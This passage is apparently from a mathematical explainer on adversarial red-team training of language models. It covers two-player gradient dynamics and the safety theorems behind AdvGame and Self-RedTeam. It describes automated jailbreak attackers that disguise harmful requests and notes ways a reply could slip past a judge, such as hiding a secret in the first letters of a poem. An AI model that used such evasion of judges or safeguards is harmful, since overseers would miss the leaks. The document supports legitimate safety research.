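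The test also applies to the example from Jin and colleagues, V = −x² + 5xy − y². Its trace is 2 − 2τ, so training with small steps stays at that defender-led point only if the attacker learns faster than the defender.

### Game B: the defender must be fast

Game B turns the curvatures around:

V = x² + 2xy + y²/2

Specialising now hurts the defender and helps the attacker. If the defender stays at x = 0, harm V is y²/2, so the attacker gains by moving y away from 0 in either direction, and the origin is not a Nash point. If the defender can reply, it chooses x = −y, which makes V equal to −y²/2. The attacker's best commitment is then y = 0, so the origin is the attacker-led Stackelberg point.

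With a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, the determinant is again 2τ, but the trace is τ − 2, so the origin is stable only when τ is below 2. At τ = 1, training converges to the attacker-led point of Game B and spirals away from the defender-led point of Game A, even though a developer would usually prefer a defender-led point.

Suppose an attacker outside training can choose any y between −1 and 2. The pair in training rests at the origin, where V = 0, but the new attacker can raise V to 2 by choosing y = 2. A better defence is x = −0.25, where V is 1.06 at both ends of the attacker's range. No other x has a lower worst case. The gradients at the origin don't show that this better defence exists.

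### Game C: a stable point that neither leader would choose

When each player has one parameter, every rest point that passes the stability test is a Stackelberg point for at least one leader. The condition τc < a requires a > 0 or c < 0. If c < 0, then b² > ac is the defender-led condition, and if a > 0, it is the attacker-led condition. Spurious rest points can therefore occur only in games with more parameters.

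Game C gives each player two. It adds Game B to a second game in separate coordinates:

V = (x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + y₁²/2) + (−x₂²/2 + 2x₂y₂ − y₂²)

The shop might have to protect both the discount code and a customer's address, with the same two models contesting each. The second bracket has a = −1, b = 2 and c = −2. Its origin is defender-led, since the attacker's best reply y₂ = x₂ makes that bracket x₂²/2. Its determinant is 2τ and its trace is 1 − 2τ, so it is stable when τ exceeds ½. The first bracket is stable when τ is below 2, so both are stable for any τ between ½ and 2, including equal speeds.

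But the origin of the whole game is neither player's Stackelberg point. The attacker could gain by changing y₁, so it is not at the local maximum that a defender-led point requires. The defender could also gain by changing x₂, which rules out an attacker-led point because the defender would have to be at a local minimum. At τ = 1 and η = 0.1, training still shrinks a disturbance to roughly 1.5% of its starting size in 100 steps. The developer would see harm level off and both gradients vanish, just as at a real equilibrium.

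Freezing the defender would expose the problem. If a small nonzero y₁ remains, training the attacker further with the same settings multiplies it by 1.1 at each step, and so by about 117 over 50 steps.

*Local Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent Ascent with Finite Timescale Separation* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2021) gives a family of games that includes Game C. The longer version of the paper also builds a game that has the same kind of point as Game C, along with two Nash points. Near the origin, this game's function V is Game C's function multiplied by 1.25. Equal-speed training that starts close enough to the origin settles there, even though the Nash points are elsewhere.

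The limits on τ shift when steps are not very small, and they depend on whether the players update together or in turn. The same kind of calculation gives these ranges for a stable origin:

| | Very small steps | Together, η = 0.1 | In turn, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | above 2 | 2.5 to 24.4 | 1.67 to 16.9 |
| Game B | below 2 | below 1.67 | below 2.5 |
| Game C | 0.5 to 2 | 0.56 to 1.67 | 0.45 to 2.5 |

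Alternating updates make the defender-led point of Game A easier to reach, but they also widen the range in which Game C's spurious point is stable. At η = 0.1, the speed ratio τ has an upper limit in Game A because the attacker's step is τη, and a large enough step overshoots the attacker's best reply. A developer who wants a very high speed ratio therefore has to slow the defender down.

A penalty for moving away from a reference can make a spurious point harder to escape. The penalty adds (λ/2)x² to V for each defender parameter and subtracts (λ/2)y² for each attacker parameter. In Game A, this lowers the required speed ratio from 2 to (2 − λ)/(1 + λ), which is 1 when λ = 0.5. But in Game C, any λ above 1 makes the origin a strict local Nash point of the penalised game. The origin is then stable at every speed ratio, even though an attacker outside training, who faces no penalty, can still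 gain by changing y₁.

### Which rest points attract training

The general theorems agree with the small games, though their conditions differ. For equal speeds, *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) assumes that V is twice differentiable and that its gradient changes at a bounded rate. Under these assumptions, if steps are small, strict local Nash points attract training, and almost no starting point leads to an unstable rest point. Training may still fail to converge, and any point it does converge to need not be Nash.

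Their simplest example of a stable point that is not Nash is V = −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2, a milder version of Game A. The trace is ¼ − τ, which is negative at τ = 1, so the defender-led origin is already stable at equal speeds. The point a developer wants can therefore fail the Nash test.

Daskalakis and Panageas also ran a two-parameter game from 10,000 random starts. Plain gradient training reached the only local Nash point in 78% of runs and a stable point that was not Nash in 19%. The remaining 3% did not converge. The optimistic method, which stops the cycling in V = xy, reached the Nash point in 35.4% of runs and other points in 54.8%. With small enough steps, every point that is stable under plain training is also stable under the optimistic method, but the optimistic method has stable points that plain training lacks. One example is the origin of V = x²/2 + 4xy + y²/2, which is an attacker-led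 point by the definitions used here. Plain training at equal speeds spirals away from it.

In a ten-parameter game with a planted Nash point, the optimistic method reached that point from 87% of starts, compared with 79.3% for plain training. So a method that stops cycling may or may not reach a better solution.

Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, found a family of zero-sum games, including Game B, with stable points that are not Nash equilibria. They regard convergence to such points as undesirable because at least one player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Their result on avoiding unstable saddle points holds when players have different learning rates and when gradients are noisy but unbiased.

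They also show that some of these results fail outside zero-sum games. When the players have separate rewards, a Nash point can be an unstable saddle, and gradient training then fails to reach it from almost every starting point. When each player has one parameter, this happens only if their interests are partly aligned, because each player's move must change the other's gradient in the same direction. Mazumdar and colleagues found many such cases among randomly sampled linear-quadratic games, a standard benchmark in which several controllers steer one linear system. Paulus and colleagues give the attacker and defender separate rewards, so the guarantee that strict Nash points attract training does not automatically apply to their setup.

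### How much faster the attacker must be

Jin and colleagues show that no fixed speed ratio works for every game. For any τ, some game has a strict defender-led point that is unstable, and another has a stable point that is neither defender-led nor attacker-led. But as τ tends to infinity, the stable points become exactly the strict local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where V is flat to second order in some direction of the attacker's parameters. The theorem assumes that V is twice differentiable and that steps are vanishingly small.

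The one-parameter formula shows why. When τ is large, one eigenvalue is close to τc, which describes the attacker adjusting to the current defender. The product of the eigenvalues is τ(b² − ac), so the other is close to −(a − b²/c), which describes the defender moving along the attacker's best replies. Both are negative when c < 0 and a − b²/c > 0, which are the conditions for a defender-led point. In Game A at τ = 100, the eigenvalues are about −95.9 and −2.1, and the defender learns almost as if it were descending V = x², the harm it faces after the attacker's best reply.

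Fiez and Ratliff proved that a finite ratio is enough for any particular equilibrium. Suppose V is twice differentiable and the matrix C is invertible at a rest point. Then the point is a strict local minimax point if and only if there is a finite τ* such that the point is stable for every τ above τ*. If the point is not a strict local minimax point, they construct a finite ratio above which it is always unstable. In Game C, the rest point is unstable for every τ above 2.

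A formula for τ* exists, but to use it a developer would need the second derivatives of V at an equilibrium that nobody has found yet. An attacker-defender pair that has settled at one rest point could also move away from it if GRPO's rescaling pushes the effective ratio of their learning speeds across a limit.

Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, work out how large the ratio must be in the worst case. Let L be an upper bound on the sizes of A, B and C near the equilibrium, and let μ be the smallest curvature of V in the attacker's parameters, ignoring its sign. The attacker's local condition number is κ = L/μ. It is large when harm bends sharply in some direction but hardly at all in one of the attacker's own directions. Li and colleagues use the function

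V = −(L/2)x² + Lxy − (μ/2)y²

to show that a ratio of κ or less can fail at any step size. With L = 2 and μ = 1 this is Game A, and κ = 2 is the limit already found. In the other direction, they prove that a ratio of 2κ is enough for local convergence with suitable steps, and that the factor 2 can be any constant above 1.

Making the attacker faster than necessary slows training. In their result, the attacker's step is fixed at the largest safe size and the defender's is τ times smaller, so the number of steps needed grows in proportion to τ. They also report that generative adversarial networks trained with equal learning rates reached good solutions on two standard image datasets, so the worst case is a poor guide to the ratio a given pair of networks needs.

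For language models, κ could be enormous, because many changes to an attacker's billions of parameters probably have almost no effect on harm, which would put μ close to zero. If μ is exactly zero, C is not invertible and the finite-ratio theorem does not apply. Zhang, Poupart and Yu found that gradient methods often fail near such degenerate minimax points (*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, 2020).

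### Guarantees that do not depend on starting nearby

All these convergence results are local, meaning they apply only to training that begins close enough to the equilibrium. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, prove a result for training that starts anywhere, but they assume much more about the attacker. V must be strongly concave in the attacker's parameters, meaning it curves downward by at least μ in every direction at every point. Those parameters must also stay within a bounded convex set. V can be any smooth function of the defender's parameters.

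The target is Φ(x), the harm after the attacker's best reply to x. With a speed ratio of 16(κ + 1)², training visits a point where the gradient of Φ is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε². The constant κ is computed from a bound on all of V's second derivatives together, which makes it about 3.6 in Game A. The prescribed ratio there is about 333, but any ratio above 2 works locally if the steps are small enough.

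The theorem guarantees only that training visits a point where the gradient of Φ is small, not that it stays there or that the last checkpoint is any good. It covers the defender but not the attacker, which may still be moving substantially at that point. A small gradient also does not show that the defender has found a minimum of Φ.

If V is concave in the attacker's parameters but not strongly so, the prescribed speed ratio grows as 1/ε⁴ and the number of gradient evaluations as 1/ε⁶, so halving the tolerance ε takes 64 times as many evaluations. The 2025 paper extends the analysis to functions with kinks, which matter because many neural networks use non-smooth components. For these functions, halving the tolerance in the concave case takes 256 times as many evaluations.

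*Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues, 2021) replaces strong concavity with the weaker Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. This condition requires the attacker's gradient to be large whenever the harm it achieves is far below the maximum possible, so the attacker cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. If the players' learning speeds differ enough, training then converges to strict local minimax points from almost every starting point.

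Neither condition seems likely to hold for an attacker that writes jailbreaks. The theorems exclude minor peaks, but an attacker that has become good at role-play may be on one, where every small change makes it worse even though a very different trick would work better.

### The term that ordinary gradients leave out

A leader can also take the follower's reply into account directly. Let r(x) be the attacker's local best reply to x. As x changes, the reply changes at the rate −C⁻¹Bᵀ, which follows from requiring ∂V/∂y to remain zero. By the chain rule, the defender's full gradient is

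∂V/∂x − B C⁻¹ ∂V/∂y

Ordinary gradient descent uses only ∂V/∂x. The second term is implicit because it comes from the equation that defines the attacker's reply. In 2019, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff proposed a learning rule in which the leader follows the full gradient, with both terms. Fiez and Ratliff use the same derivative to define a strict Stackelberg point.

In Game A, ∂V/∂x is −2x + 2y and ∂V/∂y is 2x − y. Since −BC⁻¹ equals 2, the full gradient is

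(−2x + 2y) + 2(2x − y) = 2x

The defender's update, x(t+1) = (1 − 2η)x(t), no longer depends on the attacker's parameter. It converges at any speed ratio if η is small, and the attacker follows. In Game B, the same calculation gives a gradient of −2x, so the defender moves away from the attacker-led point. It would leave the spurious point of Game C for the same reason.

The pattern holds for any number of parameters. Near a rest point where C is invertible, the full gradient is approximately (A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ)x, which no longer depends on y. With small steps, the rest point is stable when A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ ≻ 0 and C ≺ 0, which are the strict minimax conditions. The speed ratio no longer determines who leads, because the defender's update is already computed with the defender as leader.

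C⁻¹ is hard to compute accurately. For an attacker with a billion parameters, C has 10¹⁸ entries. Software can solve the necessary equation without writing out the matrix, but it still needs second-derivative information, which would be very noisy when estimated from scores on sampled text. If the attacker's objective is nearly flat in some directions, C⁻¹ also magnifies the errors.

A less compute-intensive option is to train the attacker almost to a best response before each defender step. At an exact local best response, ∂V/∂y is zero, so the implicit term vanishes and the ordinary gradient is correct. Jin and colleagues analyse this method for smooth V, assuming that the attacker always comes within a fixed margin of the highest harm possible. The defender then approaches a rest point of Φ at a rate that depends on 1/√T after T steps, up to an error set by the margin. Nobody can verify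 for a language model that the attacker's reply is this close to the global best.

### Loops with no rest point, and problems with no fast solution

Removing the spurious rest points would not guarantee convergence. Consider a small change to V = xy:

V = xy + 0.1 · (y²/2 − y⁴/4)

The origin is the only rest point. Its trace is 0.1τ, which is positive at every speed ratio, so training always moves away from it. Far from the origin, the y⁴ term pulls the pair back. In the limit of small steps, the updates follow the Van der Pol equation, a standard model of an electrical oscillator, and every start except the origin leads to the same closed loop. At equal speeds, the loop is nearly a circle of radius 1.15. But in plain V = xy, the size of the loop depends on where training starts.

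The defender's best commitment in this game is x = 0, where the attacker can achieve at most V = 0.025. At the edge of the loop, a new attacker could achieve about 2.2. Adjusting τ reshapes the loop but does not remove it.

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, showed that training can be drawn to sets like this, which contain no rest point, even in games with one parameter per player that are almost the same as V = xy. Theorems about which rest points are stable cannot rule this out. Fiez and Ratliff also note that their results do not exclude cycles, and that the region from which training converges could be arbitrarily small.

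Fiez and Ratliff's result for noisy gradients also has conditions that language-model training does not meet. It requires gradient estimates that are correct on average and learning rates that shrink on a particular schedule. GRPO rescales and caps its updates, so they do not generally average out to the gradient of V. Fiez and Ratliff also warn that, in practice, if the two learning speeds are too far apart, the fast player can settle so quickly that the slow one stops receiving useful gradients. In a GRPO loop, the defender would stop receiving useful gradients if the attacker succeeded on every sampled reply.

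Changing the algorithm may not solve the problem either. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies smooth games with constrained parameters. It considers the problem of finding an approximate local Nash point, where neither player can gain more than a small amount by a small move. Such a point always exists when the allowed moves are small enough relative to the smoothness of V, but finding one is complete for PPAD, a class of problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist but for which nobody knows a fast general method. When the allowed moves are too large to guarantee that such a point exists, deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

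The original proof relied on constraints that tie the players' choices together, so that the defender's parameters limit which parameters the attacker may use. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that the problem can be PPAD-hard even when V is just a sum of products of the players' parameters, if the players face different constraints. But two separately trained language models do not normally restrict each other's parameters. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proved that the general problem remains PPAD-hard when each player's limits are independent of the other's, even if they only keep each parameter between two fixed values.

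These are worst-case results, and the harm function of a particular attacker and defender may give a game that is much easier to solve than the hardest one of its size. But unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, smoothness and bounded parameters alone do not guarantee that even a local equilibrium can be found efficiently. A team that claims such a guarantee for language models has to identify further structure in its game.

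## The prompt-and-reply game with and without a shared network

The games so far gave each player one or two numbers to adjust and left out the order of messages. In real training, the defender sees each prompt before it answers. Whether it matters which player commits first then depends largely on whether the same parameters have to handle several prompts.

### A separate reply for every prompt

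Imagine a defender that is a huge table. For every possible prompt m, it stores a separate probability π(w | m) for each reply w. The attacker sends m with probability ρ(m), and h(m, w) is the harm done by reply w to prompt m. Then

V = the sum, over all prompts and replies, of ρ(m) · π(w | m) · h(m, w)

Each prompt has its own row in the table and its own part of the sum. Sending a prompt more often increases the weight of its whole row but doesn't change which reply is least harmful. So the defender does best to give the least harmful reply to every prompt, however often the attacker sends each one.

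In the shop, the assistant had to choose a guard before it knew which trick was coming. If it could choose after reading the prompt, role-play would succeed 10% of the time and translation 40%. The attacker would always ask for a translation and succeed 40% of the time, whether it committed first or second. Neither player needs to randomise at equilibrium, and the cycling stops. Updating one row never makes another row worse, so with exact gradients and small steps, harm on each prompt never rises.

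### A unique equilibrium under KL penalties

Paulus and colleagues use this separation to argue that their game, AdvGame, has exactly one Nash equilibrium once both players pay a KL penalty. For each prompt, the defender maximises its average reward R minus β times the KL term. The average reward is linear in the row's probabilities, and the KL term adds curvature in every direction, so each row has a single best setting:

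π*(w | m) = π_ref(w | m) · exp(R(m, w)/β) / Z(m)

Z(m) is the number that makes the row add up to 1. Once the defender's replies are fixed, each prompt has a fixed average reward for the attacker. The same argument then gives a single best attacker, which sends m with probability proportional to

ρ_ref(m) · exp(attacker's average reward for m / β)

The attacker's policy doesn't appear in the formula for π*, so an attacker that announced its prompts in advance would face the same replies as one that kept them secret. In the zero-sum game without penalties, the defender also gains nothing by announcing first, because the least harmful replies are already its best commitment.

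But AdvGame gives the players separate rewards, so a defender might gain by committing to a bad reply. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) gives an example of a leader who has a strictly dominant strategy, one that is best against everything the opponent can do, but earns more by committing to a different one. Something similar could happen in the shop. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant's best reply to role-play earns the defender 0.6 and the attacker 0.5, and its best reply to translation earns them 0.9 and 0.4. The attacker chooses role-play, so the defender gets 0.6. If the defender instead commits to answering role-play with gibberish, which earns the defender 0.3 and the attacker nothing, the attacker switches to translation and the defender gets 0.9. Subgame perfection rules out this threat because gibberish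 is not the best reply to role-play.

### When the prompt hides the request behind it

The separation also depends on the defender knowing what it is replying to. In the training loops of Paulus, Wen, Liu and their colleagues, the attacker rewrites a plain request, called the seed, and the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Paulus and colleagues write the optimal defender as a function of the prompt, the seed and the seed's class (harmful or innocent), and note that the trained defender has to infer the seed and its class from the prompt.

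This can make the best reply depend on the attacker after all. "Remind me of the code" could be a request for next month's secret code or for the public code in yesterday's newsletter. If 70% of these messages come from harmful seeds, the assistant should refuse, because refusing is wrong 30% of the time and answering 70%. If the attacker lowers that share to 30%, the assistant should answer. The attacker can then switch back, and the two can keep reacting to each other as they did in V = xy.

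AdvGame limits this by rejecting rewrites that don't preserve the seed's meaning, since a faithful rewrite should still reveal what kind of request it is. The reward design also matters because the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Liu and colleagues base the refusal reward on a classifier's label for that prompt. Wen and colleagues base it on the seed, although their safety theorem treats the reward as a function of the prompt and reply alone.

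### Two safety theorems

Liu and colleagues consider a zero-sum game in which the defender's reward r is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. Refusing scores 0. Their theorem says that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe reply, scoring −1, to some prompt m₀.
2. An attacker that always sends m₀ holds the defender's average reward to −1. The equilibrium attacker can't gain by switching, so it must already be holding the defender to −1.
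3. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against that attacker. The defender could therefore gain by switching, so the pair was not at equilibrium.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt. If the defender samples its replies, the same steps show only that its average reward on each prompt is at least 0.

Wen and colleagues prove that in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every reply the defender might sample is safe, which the paper defines as having a reward of at least 0. The theorem assumes that each prompt has some refusal or safe fallback with a reward of at least 0, so the highest reward available on any prompt, M, is also at least 0. Subgame perfection requires the defender to maximize its average reward on every prompt. It can average M by always giving a top-scoring reply, and any probability on a lower-scoring reply would bring the average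 below M. Every reply the defender might give therefore scores M and is safe.

The Nash proof derives safety from the attacker's freedom to switch to m₀. The subgame-perfect proof doesn't use the attacker's half of the equilibrium, so it would also hold with a random attacker or none at all. It assumes that the defender already replies optimally to every prompt, which is close to the conclusion.

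### How much stronger is the subgame-perfect guarantee?

Wen and colleagues describe their guarantee as stronger than the Nash guarantee because it applies to every sampled reply, while the Nash guarantee holds only on average. This is correct for the general game, but the two guarantees differ only on prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. On a prompt that the attacker does send, a Nash defender must also play a best response, so it gives no probability to any reply that scores below M.

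On other prompts, Nash equilibrium does allow bad replies, as with the requests for poems about the discount code, and *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) points out that this can happen even in zero-sum games. If the defender's average reward at equilibrium is v, the share of unsafe replies to a prompt that the attacker never sends can be at most

(M − v) / (M + 1)

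If refusing is the best the assistant can do on every request the attacker sends (v = 0) and a good poem would score 1 (M = 1), the assistant could leak the code in half its poems. But M = v under the rewards both teams use, so the bound is zero. In both loops, a safe reply earns H and a harmful one loses H. Refusing a harmful request or answering an innocent one earns another F, and doing the reverse loses F. The ideal reply to any prompt therefore earns H + F, and if the defender can always give this reply, the defender's equilibrium reward is also H + F. The attacker has no reason to switch only if replies to every other prompt average at least H + F. Since no reply can score more than that, every reply to every prompt must be ideal, including replies to prompts the attacker never sends. Apart from formatting rewards and hidden seeds, Nash equilibrium under these rewards already gives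 the guarantee that Wen and colleagues sought from subgame perfection.

### What the proofs take for granted

Both proofs require that the defender can always refuse and receive an acceptable reward for it. Under the rewards above, refusing an innocent request scores H − F, and giving a harmful answer to one scores F − H. If F is larger than H, the refusal's reward is negative and the harmful answer's is positive, so the harmful answer would count as safe under Wen and colleagues' definition. The sign of the reward separates safe from unsafe replies in every case only if H is larger than F. The ideal reply is best either way, but without that condition the proofs would have to compare the defender with one that gives ideal replies instead of one that refuses.

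Liu and colleagues run into a related problem when they extend their theorem to the game they train on, which has extra rewards for correct formatting and faithful rewriting. They treat these requirements as limits on the policies each player may use, and state that the theorem still applies. But one of the limits forbids the defender to refuse innocent requests, while the proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything. To fix this, the proof would need a permitted defender that refuses every harmful request and answers every innocent one safely. Testing whether a network can become such a defender is a large part of the training's purpose.

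The judge also has to classify replies correctly. If the assistant spells out the code in the first letters of a poem and the judge misses it, the reply counts as safe. The attacker then gets no reward for finding this leak, so training would not fix it.

The Nash proof requires an attacker that can send any prompt and change its policy while the defender's stays fixed. Liu and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only permitted attackers. They also train one network to play both roles, so in practice neither policy can change alone.

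The KL penalty weakens the guarantee even if all these assumptions hold. Wen and colleagues conclude that any single reply is safe with certainty, but the best policy under their KL-penalised training objective has the same form as π* above and gives some probability to every reply the reference model might produce. Suppose the reference model leaks the code half the time and a leak scores 1 less than a safe reply. The best penalised defender then leaks about once in 22,000 replies with β = 0.1, and 27% of the time with β = 1.

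Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say so explicitly about theirs.

### Prompts that yield no gradient

For a table, the derivative of V with respect to π(w | m) is

ρ(m) · h(m, w)

This is the one-exchange case of a formula that *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives for longer decision problems. If the attacker never sends m, the derivative is zero for every reply, and m's row of the table does not change during training. Training can therefore converge even though some attack would always work, as long as the attacker never tries it.

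Rare prompts have almost the same problem. A prompt that the attacker sends with probability 1 in 100,000 has a 78% chance of never appearing in a run of 25,000 prompts. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the harm this can cause after release. In the one-exchange game, the avoidable harm in deployment is at most the avoidable harm in training multiplied by the largest ratio, over all prompts, of deployment frequency to training frequency. Suppose an attack always succeeds but could have been blocked completely, and the attacker sends it once in 10,000 prompts. It adds 0.01 percentage points to harm in training. If it makes up 1% of deployed conversations, it adds 1 percentage point to harm in deployment, and a user who sends only this attack succeeds every time.

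In principle, a KL penalty on the attacker helps, because the best penalised attacker gives some probability to every prompt that its reference model might write. But that probability can be tiny. Suppose the reference model gives each token (word piece) in a particular 50-token prompt a probability of one in ten, so the whole prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. If this prompt always succeeds and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other prompt, then with β = 0.01, the value Liu and colleagues use, the best penalised attacker multiplies that probability by e¹⁰⁰, to about 3 in 10 million. Many similar wordings together would be more likely, but training could still not include an attack unlike anything the reference model tends to write, even if that attack never fails.

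In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues treat an unfaithful rewrite as having an infinitely negative reward, so its equilibrium probability is zero. A prompt that is not a faithful rewrite of any seed in the dataset therefore gives the defender no training signal, and the uniqueness argument doesn't determine the defender's reply to it.

A formal remedy from game theory is to make players "tremble", or choose every action with at least some small probability. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) combines trembles with a regularisation term that makes the equilibrium unique. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) also uses forced exploration to prove a convergence theorem for policy gradients, in zero-sum games where both players store their policies as tables and learn only from sampled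 play. If each player sometimes acts at random and one learns much faster than the other, the slow player's worst-case harm, averaged over training, comes within any chosen tolerance of the minimax value. When the defender is the slow player, the prescribed speed ratio τ grows as the tolerance to the power −4.5, so halving the tolerance multiplies τ by about 23.

The number of games that theorem requires grows only polynomially with the number of actions. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so random exploration would almost never produce a particular jailbreak. The theorem also requires games to start, at least occasionally, from every situation that matters. Liu and colleagues send half of their dataset's requests to the defender unchanged, which guarantees some practice on those requests but not on new attacks.

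A neural network doesn't have a separate row for each prompt, so training on one prompt changes its replies to others. This can protect the model against attacks that weren't in its training. It can also make some replies worse, and then the best policy depends on how often each prompt appears.

### One parameter, two attacks

With a complete table, one policy is best for every mix of prompts. Agarwal and colleagues note that a restricted policy class, such as neural networks of a fixed size, may not contain that policy. Restrictions can also create new points where training gets stuck. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) gives an example with two agents that earn a reward when their numbers match, but each agent sees only its own number. The agents can be at a suboptimal policy that no gradient direction improves, even though training starts from every possible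 combination of numbers. If each agent could see both numbers, this coverage would prevent them from getting stuck there.

The following game is an illustration of what sharing can do, and no one fitted it to a language model. The defender has one unit of protection and puts a share q of it on attack 1 and the rest on attack 2. The attacker sends attack 1 with probability p. Harm is

V = p(1 − q²) + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − q)²)

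The squares make specialising worthwhile, since half the protection blocks only a quarter of the attempts:

| Share of protection on attack 1 | Attack 1 succeeds | Attack 2 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| ½ | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

If the defender commits first, the attacker uses whichever attack has less protection. The defender's best choice is q = ½, which gives a minimax harm of ¾. If the attacker commits first, the defender puts all its protection on the more common attack, and harm equals the probability of the less common one. The attacker's best choice is p = ½, which gives a maximin harm of ½. A Nash equilibrium would require these two values to be equal, so there is no equilibrium for a single choice of q.

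Randomising q closes the gap, as it did in the shop. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes being able to commit to probabilities as an extra advantage for a leader. Here the developer could train a specialist network for each attack and pick one of the networks at random for each conversation. Either attack would then succeed half the time, compared with three quarters against one balanced network.

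Gradient training has trouble finding even the balanced network. Let u = q − ½ and s = p − ½. The formula for harm becomes

V = ¾ − u² − 2us

V has no curvature in the attacker's direction, and −u² pushes the defender away from balance. In the stability test, the trace is 2 at every speed ratio, so q = p = ½ is never stable. At equal speeds with η = 0.1, starting from q = 0.51 and p = 0.5 and keeping both between 0 and 1, simultaneous training ends within 50 steps at q = 1 and p = 0. At that point, all the protection is on attack 1, the attacker sends only attack 2, and every attempt succeeds. The defender's gradient there is zero because moving a small amount of protection to attack 2 would block almost nothing. A small change in q would restart training.

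Now give the attacker a penalty for straying from an even mix, by adding

−(c/2)(p − ½)²

to V, where c is the strength of the penalty. The trace becomes 2 − cτ and the determinant becomes τ(4 − 2c). For c below 2, q = p = ½ is still the defender-led point, and it is stable only when τ exceeds 2/c. With c = 1, this is Game A with the attacker's direction reversed, and the limit is again 2. With c = 0.5, the attacker has to learn more than four times as fast as the defender. These limits are for very small steps. With simultaneous updates at η = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the ratio has to exceed 10.

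The example suggests that keeping attacks diverse can help a defender with limited capacity, but only within limits. A weak penalty requires a very fast attacker. A penalty with c above 2 keeps the attacker so close to an even mix that it can't shift far enough toward an unprotected attack, so the defender gains by leaving one attack unprotected. With c = 3, for example, training can settle with all the protection on attack 1, which the attacker sends one time in six. A new attacker that uses only attack 2 always succeeds against this defender.

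The result also depends on which mix the penalty pulls the attacker towards. Suppose the attacker's reference sends attack 1 with probability 0.8, so the penalty pulls p towards that value, and c = 0.5. The rest point moves to q = 0.6 and p = 0.4. The defender over-protects against attack 1, and a new attacker that uses attack 2 succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 75% against the balanced defender.

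Giving the defender more capacity narrows the gap between minimax and maximin harm. If the defender had 1.5 units of protection, with at most one unit on each attack, minimax harm would be about 44% and maximin harm 37.5%. With two units, it could block both attacks completely, as the table defender would.

All of this depends on the two defences competing and on specialisation giving the defender an advantage. If the share of attempts blocked were proportional to protection, minimax and maximin harm would both be ½, and q = p = ½ would be a Nash equilibrium. If learning to resist role-play also helped against translation, there might be no trade-off. A developer could check whether the defences compete by training a defender further against one attack and measuring whether another attack starts to succeed more often.

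## Self-RedTeam: one network playing both sides

Sharing parameters between prompts can force a defender to weaken one defence to strengthen another. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues also share parameters between the players, so a single language model is both attacker and defender, and only its instructions determine which role it plays. This takes about half the memory of training two separate models, and each run took two to four hours on four H200 graphics processors. The team also wanted the model to find and correct its own blind spots instead of adapting to one outside attacker.

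### One round of the game

Each round starts with a seed from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and innocent prompts. Self-RedTeam uses 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half innocent. A harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, and an innocent one for a program that reads public government files. In the attacker role, the model disguises the purpose of a harmful seed or makes an innocent seed look suspicious. Half the seeds go to the defender unchanged.

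Both roles reason before they answer, and the opponent sees only the answer. After the defender replies, a classifier called WildGuard labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. These labels determine the defender's safety reward H and refusal reward F, described in the previous section, and the attacker receives the negative of their sum. Each role also gains or loses reward depending on whether it follows the required format. The attacker gains or loses further reward depending on whether its rewrite stays in the same class as the seed, harmful or innocent.

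Self-RedTeam uses the learning algorithm REINFORCE++, which, unlike GRPO, samples only one output per prompt and compares its reward with the rest of the batch. Liu and colleagues normalise the two roles' advantages separately, so the algorithm compares attacks only with other attacks. They found this particularly important for good performance. If the defender wins most rounds, a single average for both roles would make most defender outputs look good and most attacker outputs look bad because of their role.

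A KL penalty with β = 0.01 limits how far the model moves from its starting version. The full method also trains on 30,000 examples of ordinary conversation and harmless requests, with answers and reasoning generated by the starting model. Each update adds the gradient from these examples to the gradient from the game.

### How far the rewards are from zero-sum

When the two players' rewards are added together, the harm and refusal terms cancel, which leaves

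attacker's format reward + defender's format reward + attacker's faithfulness reward

If every output has the right format and every rewrite is faithful, the two players' rewards sum to a constant. Adding a constant to a player's reward doesn't change its best strategy, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. The equivalence fails when outputs differ in format or faithfulness, because one player can then gain reward without the other losing any.

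In an appendix, Liu and colleagues interpret the format and faithfulness rewards as penalties for breaking the policy limits described in the previous section. With infinitely strong penalties, the result would be a zero-sum game between permitted policies. They cite a standard result that finite penalties, if large enough, give a solution close to that game's equilibrium.

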